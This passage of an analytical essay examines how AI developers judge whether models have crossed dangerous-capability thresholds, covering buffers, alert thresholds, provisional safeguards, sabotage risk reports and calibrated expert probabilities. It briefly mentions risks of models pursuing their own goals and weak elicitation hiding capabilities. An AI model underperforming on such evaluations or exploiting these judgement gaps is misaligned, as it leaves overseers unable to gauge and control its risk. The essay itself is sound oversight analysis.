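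The difficulty is converting scale to a score. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. If the success rate in the running example rose by 2 points per doubling, the buffer would be about 5 points wide, and at 8 points per doubling it would be about 21. Evaluators who don't know how much the success rate rises per doubling can't tell whether a model that scored 35% is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were growing smoothly, but added that it might need numerical predictions later.

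In the same review, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The latest round had been three days late, which Anthropic attributed to work on improving elicitation, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason in writing. The longer interval may have been a good trade, since better elicitation reduces shared error, but it also doubles the progress that a buffer has to cover.

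Google allows itself to move an alert threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It may also adjust the thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. Both changes can be reasonable. For example, if a model sets off an alert on an easy test and then fails every harder one, the alert threshold was probably too low.

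A company under pressure to release a model may find reasons to explain away the alert. A developer could reduce this risk by basing any increase in the alert threshold on evidence other than the score that set off the alert, publishing the old and new thresholds, and getting approval from someone outside the product team. Google's procedure requires expert involvement only "as needed".

In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that appear below the critical levels and bring proportionate safeguards. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. Harm probably rises with capability rather than in a single jump, so responding in two steps fits it better than responding in one. But the lower level depends on the model's estimated ability, not on doubt about which side of a threshold the model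 is on, so it is not a provisional safeguard.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has also acted before establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The company had published plans for these protections the previous October, and such preparation makes precautions easier and faster to apply.

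Earlier in May, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company called the change minor. Narrowing a safeguard affects both losses, because a false alarm is less burdensome and a correct alarm prevents less harm. Evaluators who had set a loss ratio under the old standard would have to recalculate it.

The threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, was the next to become difficult to judge. If a model crossed it, Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for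 all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

This is a sensible use of a cheap safeguard. Suppose a report costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in harm, 5% of the $1 billion in the worked estimate. It is worth writing if the probability of a crossing exceeds 2%. Anthropic could therefore judge a crossing unlikely and still have good reason to write the report. But a report prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings.

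Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports to quantify the risk from its deployed models. Version 3.1, in April, corrected an ambiguity in the threshold for AI research. Some readers had thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. If the rate of progress rose with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would raise it by only 41%. More test runs can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold if the people reading the results have different thresholds in mind. By the end of May the policy had reached version 3.3, which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

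In late April, version 3.2 allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of the Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Outside review matters more as the assessments become more subjective, because a reader can't check a judgement as easily as a test score.

### Which parts of the rule are missing

OpenAI and Google give no loss ratio, guard band in score units or value-of-information calculation in the passages that explain how they reach a verdict. Anthropic doesn't mention any of the three in its public log of policy changes. The companies may make such calculations privately, but outsiders can't use them to check a decision.

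| Part of an expected-loss rule | Nearest equivalent in practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from both errors | OpenAI's definition of severe harm; Google's aim of balancing safety with innovation | A loss ratio |
| Probability of a crossing | "Cannot rule out" | A number |
| Guard band | Indicative thresholds, alert thresholds and Anthropic's old scaling buffer | A width based on measurement error |
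| Further testing | OpenAI's deep dives; Google's expert analysis | The value of a test and a rule for stopping |
| Provisional safeguards | OpenAI's controls on Astra; Anthropic's ASL-3 precautions | An expiry date and scores for removal |

The phrase "cannot rule out" is ambiguous without the missing numbers. In the running example, if it means a probability above 5%, it covers any model that scores above 41.8%. If it means a probability above 1%, it covers any model that scores above 38.4%. A reader can't tell which standard a company applied, or whether it applied the same one to its next model.

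OpenAI and Google also consider what competitors have released. If similar models are already available with few protections, Google may count the added risk from its release as low. Koessler and colleagues warned that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly. OpenAI places more limits on this reasoning. Before weakening its safeguards in response to a competitor, it must confirm the competitor's release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

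### The case for judgement and the case against it

OpenAI has good reasons to defend "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An expert can question whether a test was sound instead of taking the score as given, as a formula does. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a mechanical rule would have put the probability that it had crossed the threshold near 100%, even if the model had memorised every answer. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and built another test.

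The thresholds are descriptions of capabilities, such as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Converting such a description into a success rate can introduce more error than the guard band removes. Expert demonstrations, forecasts and incidents don't fit easily on the same scale as a test score. A company that publishes an exact cutoff also gives its own staff a number to aim for.

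However, judgement without recorded numbers is easily biased. The company that decides also pays for the delay, and after an unwelcome result it can give more weight to whichever evidence favours release. Anthropic's 2024 review is a mild example. The company failed to establish its buffer, judged for itself that the failure posed minimal risk and then changed the policy. That assessment may well have been right, but outsiders could not test it against a standard set beforehand. Google likewise concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

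Much of the conflict disappears if experts judge the probability and a rule fixed in advance determines the action. An expected-loss rule needs a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, but that number doesn't have to come from a formula. Suppose five members of an advisory group consider all the evidence on a model and privately write down 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. The average is 17%. With the losses from the three-action calculation, provisional safeguards have the lowest expected loss between about 3.8% and 32%, so four of the five members would choose them, as would the group using its average. The fifth would choose full safeguards, and the group could ask what evidence would bring that member's estimate closer to the others.

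Written probabilities would also let a company check its judgement later, when wider use and better elicitation have revealed more about each model. If the group gave each of 20 models a 10% probability of having crossed the threshold, about two should turn out to have crossed it. If those probabilities were right, there would be about a 12% chance that none had crossed and only about a 4% chance that five or more had. Five or more would therefore be a strong sign that the group had been too confident that the models were below the threshold. A company with a few releases a year would need several years to detect anything but large errors, unless it pooled its records with those of other developers.
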